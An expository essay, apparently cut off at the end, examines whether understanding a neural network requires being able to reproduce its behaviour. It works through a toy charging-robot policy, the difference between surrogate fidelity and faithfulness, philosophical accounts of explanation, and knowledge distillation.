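# Whether understanding a learned model requires being able to reproduce its behaviour

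## What it means to reproduce a learned model's behaviour

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. Engineers can copy such a network, read every number in it and compute its output for any input, but they usually cannot explain how it gets from input to output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate this with networks that play the board game Go well enough to beat world champions. The code that defines and trains such a network fills a few computer screens, and students learn it in a course. Anyone with the trained network's file can read all its weights and inspect any stage of the calculation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels able to say how the network picks one move over another, except by pointing to the weights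 and the arithmetic.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts today's largest AI systems with a food-delivery app. The app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a language model chose certain words when it summarised a document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI laboratory now has a team trying to find out what its own AI is doing.

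People often treat the ability to reproduce something as a test of understanding it, in the spirit of the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. But someone with a neural network's file can reproduce the network by copying it, without understanding how it works. If reproducing a model's behaviour is a test of understanding, it has to mean something other than copying the file, and it might mean several things.

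### Networks, policies and a small robot

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, often after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm shows the network examples and adjusts the weights to improve the output when it is wrong, so nobody picks the final values by hand.

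A policy is a rule for choosing actions from situations. A learned policy is one acquired by training, usually in the form of a network's weights. For example, a Go network has a learned policy that takes a board position and returns a move. The weights stay fixed once training stops, but the activation, the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while it processes an input, changes from one input to the next.

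An invented robot gives an example simple enough to check by hand of how these pieces fit together. The robot's state consists of its battery level b and its distance to the charger d, each a whole number from 0 to 9. In each of the 100 possible states, it either charges or carries on working. Its learned policy is to charge when b ≤ d, which is true in 55 states. Through an unintended quirk of training, it also charges when b = 9 and d = 0, with a full battery and the charger right beside it.

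One network that would behave this way has a middle layer with two units. The first computes d − b. The second computes b − d − 8 and passes the result on only if it is positive, which happens in a single state, b = 9 and d = 0. The output is the first number plus ten times the second, and the robot charges when the output is zero or more. At b = 3 and d = 5, the middle layer's activation is (2, 0), the output is 2, and the robot charges. At b = 9 and d = 0, the activation is (−9, 1), the output is 1, and the robot charges again, but for a reason unrelated to running out of power. This is easy to see in a network this small, but a large language model has billions of weights, and its units are not labelled.

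### Five things that people call reproduction

The simplest way to reproduce a model's behaviour is to run a copy of it. If an engineer loads the robot's weights onto a second robot, the second will behave exactly like the first, quirk included, even if the engineer knows nothing about either. Even a complete inventory of parts may not explain a system's behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare research on brains with research on artificial networks, note that scientists mapped all the neurons and connections in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

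A team can also retrain the model, following the same recipe of data, design and training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the recipe is the part that people do understand, since it fits into a few pages and lets engineers build useful variants. But the recipe only explains how networks of this kind come about. An engineer who retrains the robot's network might get the same quirk, a different one, or none, and she can't tell which from reading the recipe.

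To simulate a model is to work out what it will output on a given input without running it. Someone who has learned that the robot charges when b ≤ d can predict that it will charge when b = 3 and d = 5. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a test of this ability called forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's decision without access to the model.

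Rebuilding a model is more demanding because one has to construct a new system that behaves like it from an explanation alone, so the explanation must cover every case and not just the one at hand. Lillicrap and Kording imagine a descriptive language good enough for a programmer to write a strong Go player directly, without training. Something like this exists for tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for a player that never loses, even though the game can run in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has such rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has around 10^1600 reasonably probable games, and they expect any small set of rules to leave out a lot of what would improve play further. A table of cases, which works well for a robot with 100 states, is infeasible for Go.

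The fifth kind is reproducing a network's internal activations. A method describes an activation in words, and a second system that has only those words tries to reconstruct the numbers. For the robot, "the distance exceeds the battery level by two, and the second unit is off" would be enough to recover (2, 0). Success shows that the words contain the information in that activation, but not what the network goes on to do with it. Barez and colleagues count decoding internal states into ordinary language among the main ways of studying networks from the inside, but they also report the concern that some of what networks compute may have no accurate description in human language.

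### Necessary or sufficient

The reproduction requirement is the claim that nobody understands a model's behaviour unless they can reproduce it by some means other than running the model or a copy. If running the model counted, anyone who had the file would meet the requirement. A counterexample would be someone who understands a policy but cannot reproduce it. One candidate is an engineer who knows that the robot compares its battery with its distance, and knows why that is sensible, but has never heard of the quirk. She seems to understand the policy, yet she will mispredict one state in 100. A defender of the requirement can answer that she doesn't understand the quirk, which is the one thing about this robot that would surprise her.

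A different claim is that reproduction is sufficient, so that anyone who can reproduce the behaviour understands it. A counterexample would be someone who has memorised what the robot does in each of the 100 states but may never have noticed a pattern. One can accept either claim and reject the other, and how plausible each is depends on the kind of reproduction. Retraining seems insufficient for understanding, since companies that train models complain that they don't understand the results. Being able to simulate the model is a much more plausible requirement, because it would be odd to say that someone understands a policy if she could not say what the robot would do in even one state.

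The words "sufficient" and "necessary" can cause confusion because researchers also apply them to parts of a network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a handful of connections that determine whether a small model ends quoted text in computer code with a single or a double quotation mark. The connections are sufficient because they can still perform this task after researchers remove the rest of the model, and necessary because the model fails at it without them. This is a claim about which parts of the model produce the behaviour, and it leaves open what a person needs in order to understand the model.

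### Matching the outputs and describing the process

An explanation is something one person can give another, such as a rule, a diagram or a paragraph of text. Understanding is a state of the person, who shows it by predicting the next case, saying what would have to change for the outcome to be different, and noticing when something is wrong. A reader can be given a correct explanation and still not understand. Machine-learning researchers often use "explanation" more narrowly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an explanation in this sense as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the behaviour of the original model. Researchers also call this a surrogate, a simpler model that someone trains or writes to imitate the one they want to explain.

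How well a surrogate imitates the original is a matter of counting. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs with the same output) ÷ (number of inputs compared)

A full 100-row table of the robot's policy has a fidelity of 100 per cent. The rule "charge when b ≤ d" matches the policy in 99 states and misses only the quirk. The rule "charge when b ≤ 4", which ignores distance, matches it in 74 states. It charges in 10 states where the policy would keep working, and keeps working in 16 where the policy would charge.

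Fidelity measures agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats the model as an oracle. A surrogate that repeats the robot's pointless charging therefore scores higher than one that leaves it out, even if the second would make a better robot. The score also depends on which inputs are included and how they are weighted. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines a version of fidelity that weights each input by its probability. Suppose the robot makes one decision in five while it sits fully charged at the charger. The rule that matched 99 states out of 100 then matches only 80 per cent of the robot's decisions.

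Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Usage varies, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures a model's true behaviour. Still, matching a model's outputs is different from describing how it produces them, as an example from Rudin shows. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history, but not explicitly on race. Since race correlates with both in the data, a surrogate that used race could match such a model's predictions fairly well while giving a false account of what the model computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way when it fitted a surrogate that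 included race to COMPAS, a proprietary model widely used in the American justice system, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Outputs can agree while processes differ because the same job can usually be done in more than one way. He and colleagues illustrate this with a cash register, borrowing three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. Knowing that the register adds doesn't tell us whether it uses decimal or binary numbers, or whether it is made of gears or silicon. The robot's policy can also be carried out in different ways. If the two-unit network were replaced with one that has a hundred units, each of which responds to a single state and has learned its own answer for it, the robot would behave exactly as before, but nothing inside it would compare battery with distance. No test of its behaviour could reveal the change, because there are no further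 states to try.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers who test explanations for faithfulness often assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The hundred-unit network is a counterexample to the assumption that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. The assumption that the same reasoning implies the same predictions holds up better, since an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's has at least left something out. Low fidelity is therefore evidence against an explanation's faithfulness, but even perfect fidelity doesn't establish it.

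Other evidence has to come from inside the network. Researchers can see all of the network's arithmetic, but they cannot see directly which part of it was the reason for the output. They therefore rely on indirect measures, which, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns, rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which an explanation must name internal variables, predict new examples and be testable by interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the inside of the network. An intervention would show which of the two possible networks the robot has. Adding 1 to the first unit of the two-unit network makes the robot start charging in nine more states, all those where b is exactly one more than d, whereas changing any one unit of the hundred-unit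 network alters what the robot does in at most one state.

Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would be the model itself, and that an explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time cannot be trusted, because its user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10 per cent. Jacovi and Goldberg argue instead that, because every explanation loses information, researchers should give up on strict faithfulness and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or range of inputs.

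It is not obvious which of these three accounts of the robot gives understanding. The 100-row table is never wrong but doesn't explain why one row differs from the next. "Charge when b ≤ d" is short and, if the robot runs on the two-unit network, describes the comparison the network makes, but anyone who relies on it will not understand why a fully charged robot stays on its charger. "Charge when b ≤ 4" is cruder, but it might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a robot with a battery level of 2 is likely to be charging. An owner who wonders why the robot turned back halfway through a job may well want a different account from an inspector who has to certify that it never charges without need.

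## Philosophical arguments for and against requiring reproduction

The idea that people understand what they can make dates back at least to 1710, when the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote in a treatise that the true and the made are interchangeable. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, reads this as a theory of scientific knowledge and as Vico's answer to scepticism. If only the maker of a thing can fully know it, people can fully know mathematics, because they invented it, but only God can fully know nature. Vico later defended the study of history, which Descartes had disparaged. *The New Science of Giambattista Vico* points out that he thought people could know history because they had made it too.

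It is less clear who makes a learned policy, since an algorithm sets the weights. A geometer puts in every step of a proof herself and knows why it is there, but nobody does that for a Go network. So Vico's principle doesn't imply that a company understands the models it trains, though it does suggest that someone who could rebuild the policy by hand, writing each step, would understand it.

Feynman's version, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", was on his blackboard when he died in 1988, as shown in the Caltech Archives photograph *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988). The blackboard also had a reminder to know how to solve every problem that has already been solved, so by "create" he probably meant working out a result from scratch. The remark implies that being able to create something is necessary for understanding it, but not that it is sufficient. Feynman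 also said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, even though physicists use it to predict measurements extremely accurately.

### Growing a pattern

The social scientist Joshua Epstein turned a similar slogan into a research method. He works with agent-based models, which are simulations in which many simple agents, standing for people or firms, follow rules and interact. Epstein (1999) described the procedure: put a varied population of agents in a suitable space, let them interact by simple local rules, and see whether they generate the large-scale pattern that needs explaining. This doesn't have to involve a computer. His motto, which *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) quotes in order to criticise it, is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, also wrote it as a formula:

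∀x (¬Gx → ¬Ex)

Epstein holds that explaining any pattern requires growing it, which means producing it in a simulation of interacting individuals. Many theories in social science show only that a society would stay in a certain arrangement once it got there. Epstein wants to know how people with limited information, who deal mostly with their neighbours, could have got there in a reasonable amount of time.

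A famous example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Sullivan describes in detail in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. Eventually the coins stop moving, and the two kinds occupy separate areas. The rules don't specify segregation, and they represent only a fairly mild preference for neighbours of the same kind, so the model shows that segregation could arise without any institution enforcing it.

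The standard reply to Epstein is that several different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Lenders and landlords who steer families to different districts could also produce a segregated city, and we couldn't tell from the map alone which had happened. If all real segregation came from institutional racism, Schelling's coins would still form the same pattern, but they wouldn't explain segregation in any actual city. Sullivan notes that researchers tested the model against real moving decisions only many years later, and found limited evidence that preferences like those in the model are a cause.

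This reply does not refute the formula, which requires growing a pattern in order to explain it but does not imply that growing it is enough. Epstein accepts that it might not be enough. He imagines a version of researchers' simulations of the Anasazi, a people who once lived in the American Southwest, in which the agents reach the historically correct settlement pattern by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded. Nobody would take that as an explanation of where the Anasazi lived.

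The reply matters more for neural networks than for coins, because training is an efficient way to find some mechanism that produces a target behaviour. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a similar procedure for agent-based models, in which the researcher starts from a pattern and a program evolves agents that generate it. Neural networks come about in much the same way, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that engineers grow them rather than build them. Growing a behaviour this way is not enough to explain it, and neither is retraining a model. Epstein's rule is therefore plausible, at most, as a necessary condition, and the growing has to start from rules that the explainer can state.

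### Explanation as prediction

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the requirement a more systematic basis. He held that an explanation is an argument whose premises include at least one law of nature and some particular facts, and whose conclusion states the thing to be explained. For example, this metal rod got longer because somebody heated it and all metals expand when heated. Anyone who knew those premises in advance could have predicted the change in length. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ mainly in whether the event has already happened. If he is right, anyone who can explain why the robot charged at b = 3 and d = 5 could have predicted that it would, and so can simulate the policy on at least that input.

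Hempel proposed, with some doubt, that a good prediction should also be able to serve as an explanation. Learned models give a good reason to doubt this. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, describes an ensemble of 32 neural networks that forecast global weather from a few variables, such as temperature two metres above the ground, at two earlier times, along with some information about terrain and sunlight. Their designers used almost no meteorology, but the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have outperformed conventional models. Someone can use such a network to predict that tomorrow will be cold without knowing why.

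Some explanations could not have served as predictions. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, a doctor explains a patient's paresis, a form of brain damage, by his untreated syphilis, since nobody gets paresis without it. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so the doctor couldn't have predicted it. Explanations of neural networks are often like this. Sullivan mentions an image classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. An engineer could explain one of its mistakes by pointing to the snow, even if the classifier gets some other dogs in snow right and she can't predict which ones. Hempel replied to cases like Scriven's that the explanation is incomplete. That seems correct, but most of the explanations people give each other are incomplete in the same way, and they still seem to provide some understanding.

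### Understanding without working everything out

Scientists do not usually want a perfect copy of what they study. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson quotes an old remark that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. A second cat would reproduce nearly everything about the first without explaining any of it. Several philosophers have tried to say what an explanation offers that a copy does not, and their answers tend to require less than full reproduction.

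Henk de Regt holds that someone understands a phenomenon if she has an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the evidence and rests on a theory that is intelligible to her. A theory is intelligible to her if she can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. His best-known example is the kinetic theory of gases, according to which a gas consists of moving molecules. If someone heats a gas in a sealed container, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without knowing any numbers or following individual molecules.

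In the same way, an engineer who knows that the robot compares its battery with its distance can conclude, without doing any subtraction, that moving the charger further away will never make it stop charging. She is wrong about one case. Because of the quirk, a fully charged robot at its charger is charging, and it goes back to work if somebody moves the charger one step away.

De Regt's criterion relaxes the reproduction requirement to a rough ability to simulate. The physicist can't predict the pressure to three decimal places, but she can predict that it will rise, and if she couldn't, de Regt would deny that the theory was intelligible to her. But Thompson points out that people can fully understand a false theory, so intelligibility isn't enough for understanding. The rule "Charge when b ≤ 4" is perfectly intelligible, yet anyone who relied on it would make quick predictions that were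 often wrong. Thompson also emphasises that intelligibility depends on the skills and tools available at the time, so a network that nobody can reason about today may become intelligible later.

James Woodward's account leads to a similar conclusion. He holds that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who knows why the robot charged at b = 3 and d = 5 should be able to say that it would have kept working if the charger had been only two steps away. A person can answer many such questions without being able to answer all of them. Woodward regards an explanation as deeper when it covers a wider range of changes, so his account doesn't set a point at which understanding requires reproducing the whole policy.

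A person who has memorised the 100-row table can answer every question about changes to the battery level or distance. But she can't say what would happen if somebody altered the first unit of the network, because the table contains no information about the network's units. Answers to questions like that are a large part of what researchers hope to get from looking inside a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that an account of the parts responsible for a behaviour is valuable largely because it shows how someone could change or control that behaviour.

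### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods in an explanation, challenge the requirement more directly. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. A common derivation of the law falsely assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. Michael Strevens argues that an explanation should contain only what makes a difference to the thing explained. On his view, the false assumption is harmless and even informative, because it conveys that collisions make no difference to the law. Catherine Elgin goes further, arguing that some falsehoods are permanent parts of good science because they draw attention to a feature that the simplified model shares with the real thing.

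Like the collisions, the robot's second unit can sometimes be left out of an explanation. It outputs zero when b = 3 and d = 5, so an explanation of why the robot charged then can omit it, or even claim that the network has only one unit. A system rebuilt from that explanation would get one state wrong. If Strevens is right, this doesn't count against the explanation of what the robot did at b = 3. But an explanation of what it does at b = 9 and d = 0 must include the second unit, because there the unit changes what the robot does. Whether a detail can be left out therefore depends on what is being explained, and "the robot's behaviour" could mean one decision or all 100.

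Rudin's worry that users of an approximate explanation can't tell where it fails applies here too. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down, for example at very high pressures, and they stop using it there. The engineer who has never heard of the quirk doesn't know where her rule fails. Her rule is an idealisation in the sense that it leaves something out, but it's hard to call a falsehood deliberate when nobody has noticed it. Somebody has to check before anyone can claim that an omitted part makes no difference. They could do this by running the model on many inputs, which is a good way to test an explanation even if it isn't a way to understand the model. So an explainer who idealises doesn't have to reproduce every detail, provided that she or somebody else has looked into what the missing details do.

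### Understanding as an ability

Some philosophers hold that understanding consists of certain abilities, or at least requires them. This raises the question of whether those abilities amount to being able to reproduce a model's behaviour.

Stephen Grimm describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on each other, which shows in an ability to anticipate how changing one part would affect the rest. This is close to Woodward's view that explanations answer what-if questions, except that Grimm attributes the ability to the person. The ability amounts to simulating changed cases, and it comes in degrees.

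Alison Hills, as Beisbart presents her view, gives a longer list of abilities. Suppose p is the fact that the robot charged and q is the explanation, that its battery level didn't exceed its distance. Someone who understands why p must be able to follow another person's explanation and put it in her own words. She must also be able to infer p from q, to supply q when told p, and to do both in similar cases, where the facts are p′ and q′. For example, if she learns that the battery was at 4 and the distance was 2, she should conclude that the robot kept working.

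Hills requires less than reproduction in that the inferences only have to extend to cases similar to the original, but more in that people must also be able to go from an action back to the reason for it. Reproducing a policy only means going from situations to actions. A person who has memorised the table can't give the reasons, even though she never mispredicts. The engineer who hasn't heard of the quirk can give them nearly everywhere, but if she sees the robot charging with a full battery right next to the charger, she can't explain it. Whether this means that she doesn't understand why the robot charged at b = 3 depends on whether the two cases are similar enough, which Hills's list doesn't settle. This problem is minor for my robot but could be more serious for a large model, where similar-looking inputs may go through quite different parts of the network.

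Daniel Wilkenfeld's account comes closest to the reproduction requirement. He connects understanding with compression, so a person understands some data if she has a much shorter representation of it that she can use. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe his idea, the explanation should let her reproduce the data or predict new data. The robot's table contains 100 yes-or-no answers, which take 100 bits. "Charge when b ≤ d" replaces 99 of them with a short rule. Adding the exception takes only seven more bits, which are enough to identify one state in 100. Together, the rule and the exception reproduce the policy perfectly.

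Some policies have no short description. There are 2^100 possible tables for the robot, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short descriptions. If training had produced a table without such a description, Wilkenfeld's account would imply that nobody could understand it to any great degree, however carefully they studied it. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compact rules for Go are a version of the same concern.

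Compression isn't sufficient for understanding either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. A computer can recover the full text from the zip file, but a person can't read the compressed file directly. The short representation has to be one that a person can reason with, so understanding still depends on the abilities that Grimm and Hills describe.

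### Understanding a model and understanding the world through it

Scientists who use a neural network often care less about the network than about something in the world, such as a disease, and they can learn about the world without understanding how the network works. Suppose the robot learned its policy by trial and error in a real building. Its habit of charging when b ≤ d might suggest to its owner that each step of the journey uses about one unit of charge. The owner would then have discovered something about the robot's motor and the building's floors, without needing to know whether the policy runs on two network units or a hundred.

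Sullivan argues that when scientists fail to understand the world through an opaque model, the main problem is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the opacity itself. One of her examples is a climate model that has to compute factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this recursively, by putting off each multiplication until it has worked out the smaller factorial, or iteratively, by keeping a running product. A climate scientist can understand the weather pattern that the model explains without knowing which method the program uses. Sullivan accepts that understanding would be very limited if people knew only a model's inputs and outputs. But she thinks researchers know more than this about neural networks, because they know how they trained and tested the networks and have indirect ways of checking which features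 matter.

To support this, she compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque:

- A network that classifies photographs of moles can help doctors understand why some moles need a biopsy, because there is already a lot of evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer.
- The Deep Patient model learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its designers suspected that routine screening was to blame, which suggests that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. It points to correlations worth investigating, but doesn't yet explain why people fall ill.
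- Another network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time, and the figure for women was 83 per cent. The researchers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, so Sullivan thinks that it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

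Since the opacity is the same in each case and the understanding is not, she concludes that the link makes the difference.

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this comparison shows that the link matters, but not that opacity is irrelevant. They also reject the analogy with factorials. Anyone who uses a factorial program knows which function it computes and could write it down in a line. Nobody can do this for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if images are just 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. The network computes a complicated approximation to a function that nobody can write down either.

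Räz and Beisbart argue mainly that a model can make good predictions for the wrong reasons. They cite a model for deciding which patients to admit to hospital that predicted well overall but was dangerously wrong about one group. Learning about the disease from a model like this requires knowing about the model itself, specifically which features it uses. They also argue that researchers have no settled theory of why neural networks work on new data. In one experiment, researchers randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images, and the networks learned the shuffled labels anyway. The same kind of network can therefore memorise noise or find a real pattern, and existing theory couldn't explain what made the difference.

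Sullivan could respond that a model that relies on a misleading feature has a bad link to the world, which is the problem she identified. Räz and Beisbart answer that the link can't be separated from how the model works, because finding out how the features work together is a way of reducing link uncertainty. This seems right to the extent that scientists want to know why something happens. If they only want a promising hypothesis to test, an opaque model can provide it, and Räz and Beisbart agree. Beisbart later reached a similar compromise. He argues that to understand why something is so, a person needs a correct explanation that she accepts with good reason and can reason with. A network that predicts well might contain such an explanation, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation or reason with it. They can still use the network as one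 tool in a longer investigation.

Sullivan's argument shows at most that someone can learn about skin moles from a network whose decisions they cannot reproduce. This is not a counterexample to the reproduction requirement, which concerns understanding the model's own behaviour. Sullivan agrees that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works.

### A definition for neural networks

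Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed a definition for the opposite aim, explaining the network itself. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms, only if it meets four conditions. It must be about the model and not the larger system around it, which might include a search tool or a method of choosing among the model's suggested words. It must be "ontic", meaning that the things it mentions really exist. It must also be causal and mechanistic, going step by step from input to output without gaps, and it must be falsifiable.

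The condition about mechanisms rules out some explanations that Hempel would allow. For example, saying that a rod expanded because it was heated and all metals expand when heated only cites a law. A mechanistic explanation would add that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and makes the rod longer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define an explanation as "explanatorily faithful" over a range of inputs to the extent that the value it gives for each layer i, s_i, closely matches the network's activation at that layer, x_i. For the robot at b = 3 and d = 5, the middle layer's activation is (2, 0). The explanation "subtract the battery from the distance, then check for the quirk" can give both numbers. The 100-row table gives neither, even though its outputs are always right. The explanation should also be detailed enough that somebody could turn it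 into a working program. This amounts to rebuilding the model and reproducing its activations as well as its behaviour.

By this measure alone, however, a copy of the network would be a perfect explanation, since all its activations match. The measure must also require that people can understand the explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do want explanations to be short and usable. They call the conjecture that such explanations exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, the principle is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that it is true, and they acknowledge that a network might depend on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms.

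The definition also fits poorly with the views of Strevens and Elgin. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that use idealisations to aid understanding or prediction. But they say that researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise. Choosing a level of precision means leaving things out, so they seem to need a principle like Strevens's for deciding which omissions are acceptable. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and suggest that researchers should judge a way of dividing it up by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

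What an explainer needs to be able to do therefore varies a good deal from one account to another:

| Account | What the explainer must be able to do | Does this amount to reproduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Vico, Feynman | Make the thing, or work it out from scratch | Yes, rebuilding |
| Epstein | Grow the pattern from simple rules | Yes, but only the overall pattern |
| Hempel | Derive the outcome from laws and facts | Simulation of the case explained |
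| De Regt | See typical consequences without exact calculation | Rough simulation |
| Woodward, Grimm | Say what would change if something else changed | Simulation of some altered cases |
| Strevens, Elgin | Pick out what matters, omitting or distorting the rest | Not of the omitted details |
| Hills | Reason from explanation to outcome and back in similar cases | Simulation of similar cases, plus the reverse inference |
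| Wilkenfeld | Use a short representation to recover or predict the data | Yes, nearly in full |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Give runnable steps that match the network's activations | Yes, including the activations |

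## Copying, distilling and retraining a model

Copying a network's file reproduces its behaviour and explains nothing, but someone who thinks reproduction is enough for understanding could dismiss copying as cheating. In distillation, engineers train a second network, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher, without copying any weights.

### Training a student to imitate a teacher

The standard distillation procedure comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). An engineer starts with a trained teacher, which may be one large network or the average of several. She collects inputs, such as images, for which she doesn't need to know the right answers. She runs the teacher on each input and records the probability it gives to every possible answer. Then she adjusts the weights of a second network, the student, until its probabilities are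 close to the teacher's.

These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's top answer alone. A classifier might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, but the probability that it shows a carrot will be many times smaller. With handwritten digits, the teacher might give a particular 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Numbers this small have almost no effect on training, so the engineer first evens them out with a setting called the temperature, T. The network computes a score z for each answer, and the probability of answer i is

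q_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. At a temperature of 20, the teacher gives 2, the correct answer for that digit, only about twice the probability of 3, and gives 3 about 1.4 times the probability of 7. These closer probabilities let the student learn which 2s look like 3s. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1.

In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then tried removing every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised about 87 per cent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 per cent after they corrected one number that had made it too unlikely to answer "3". It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large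 network gave for images of other digits.

Distillation also works for policies. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) applied it to networks that play Atari video games, and students with a fifteenth as many parameters scored about as well as their teachers. Many of these games are so predictable that a student could have done well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, the researchers started each test from a position that a human expert had reached.

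An engineer who distils a policy has reproduced it, at least roughly, without running the original or a copy. She needs to understand distillation, but she doesn't need to know how the teacher plays, and training the student won't show her. Hinton and colleagues suggest thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of its weights. In this sense, the student gains the teacher's knowledge without any person acquiring it. A smaller network isn't necessarily easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, do not readily compress to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and that people can't make sense of the compressed versions.

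### How good the imitation is

Some of the Atari students scored higher than their teachers, which an exact copy couldn't have done. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured students' fidelity, meaning how often their top answers matched their teachers' on test inputs. Fidelity exceeded 99 per cent for a small network that reads handwritten digits, but was far lower for a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The larger student had the same design as its teacher, so some setting of its weights would have matched the teacher perfectly, but training didn't find it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) similarly reports that fidelity always fell short of 100 per cent.

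A student can agree often with its teacher just because both are usually right. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and another that is right 75 per cent of the time must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compare each student with one distilled from an unrelated teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models between students' performance and their agreement with their teachers, so good performance isn't strong evidence of close imitation either.

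Reproducing a model's behaviour is not sufficient for understanding it. The digit-reading student agreed with its teacher more than 99 per cent of the time, but the researchers knew no more than before about how the teacher recognised digits.

The student may not work in the same way as the teacher, so studying it could be misleading. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the small language model GPT2 with DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers. They disabled parts of each model in turn to see which ones mattered for continuing a sequence of numbers scattered through short sentences. The teacher had a component that detected repeated items, but they found no counterpart in the student, which relied more heavily on fewer parts. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training students to match the teacher's internal circuits as well as its outputs. This might give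 the student a similar process, but an algorithm would still do the matching, whereas a programmer who wrote the student's weights by hand would need a reason for each one.

### Better predictions, less understanding

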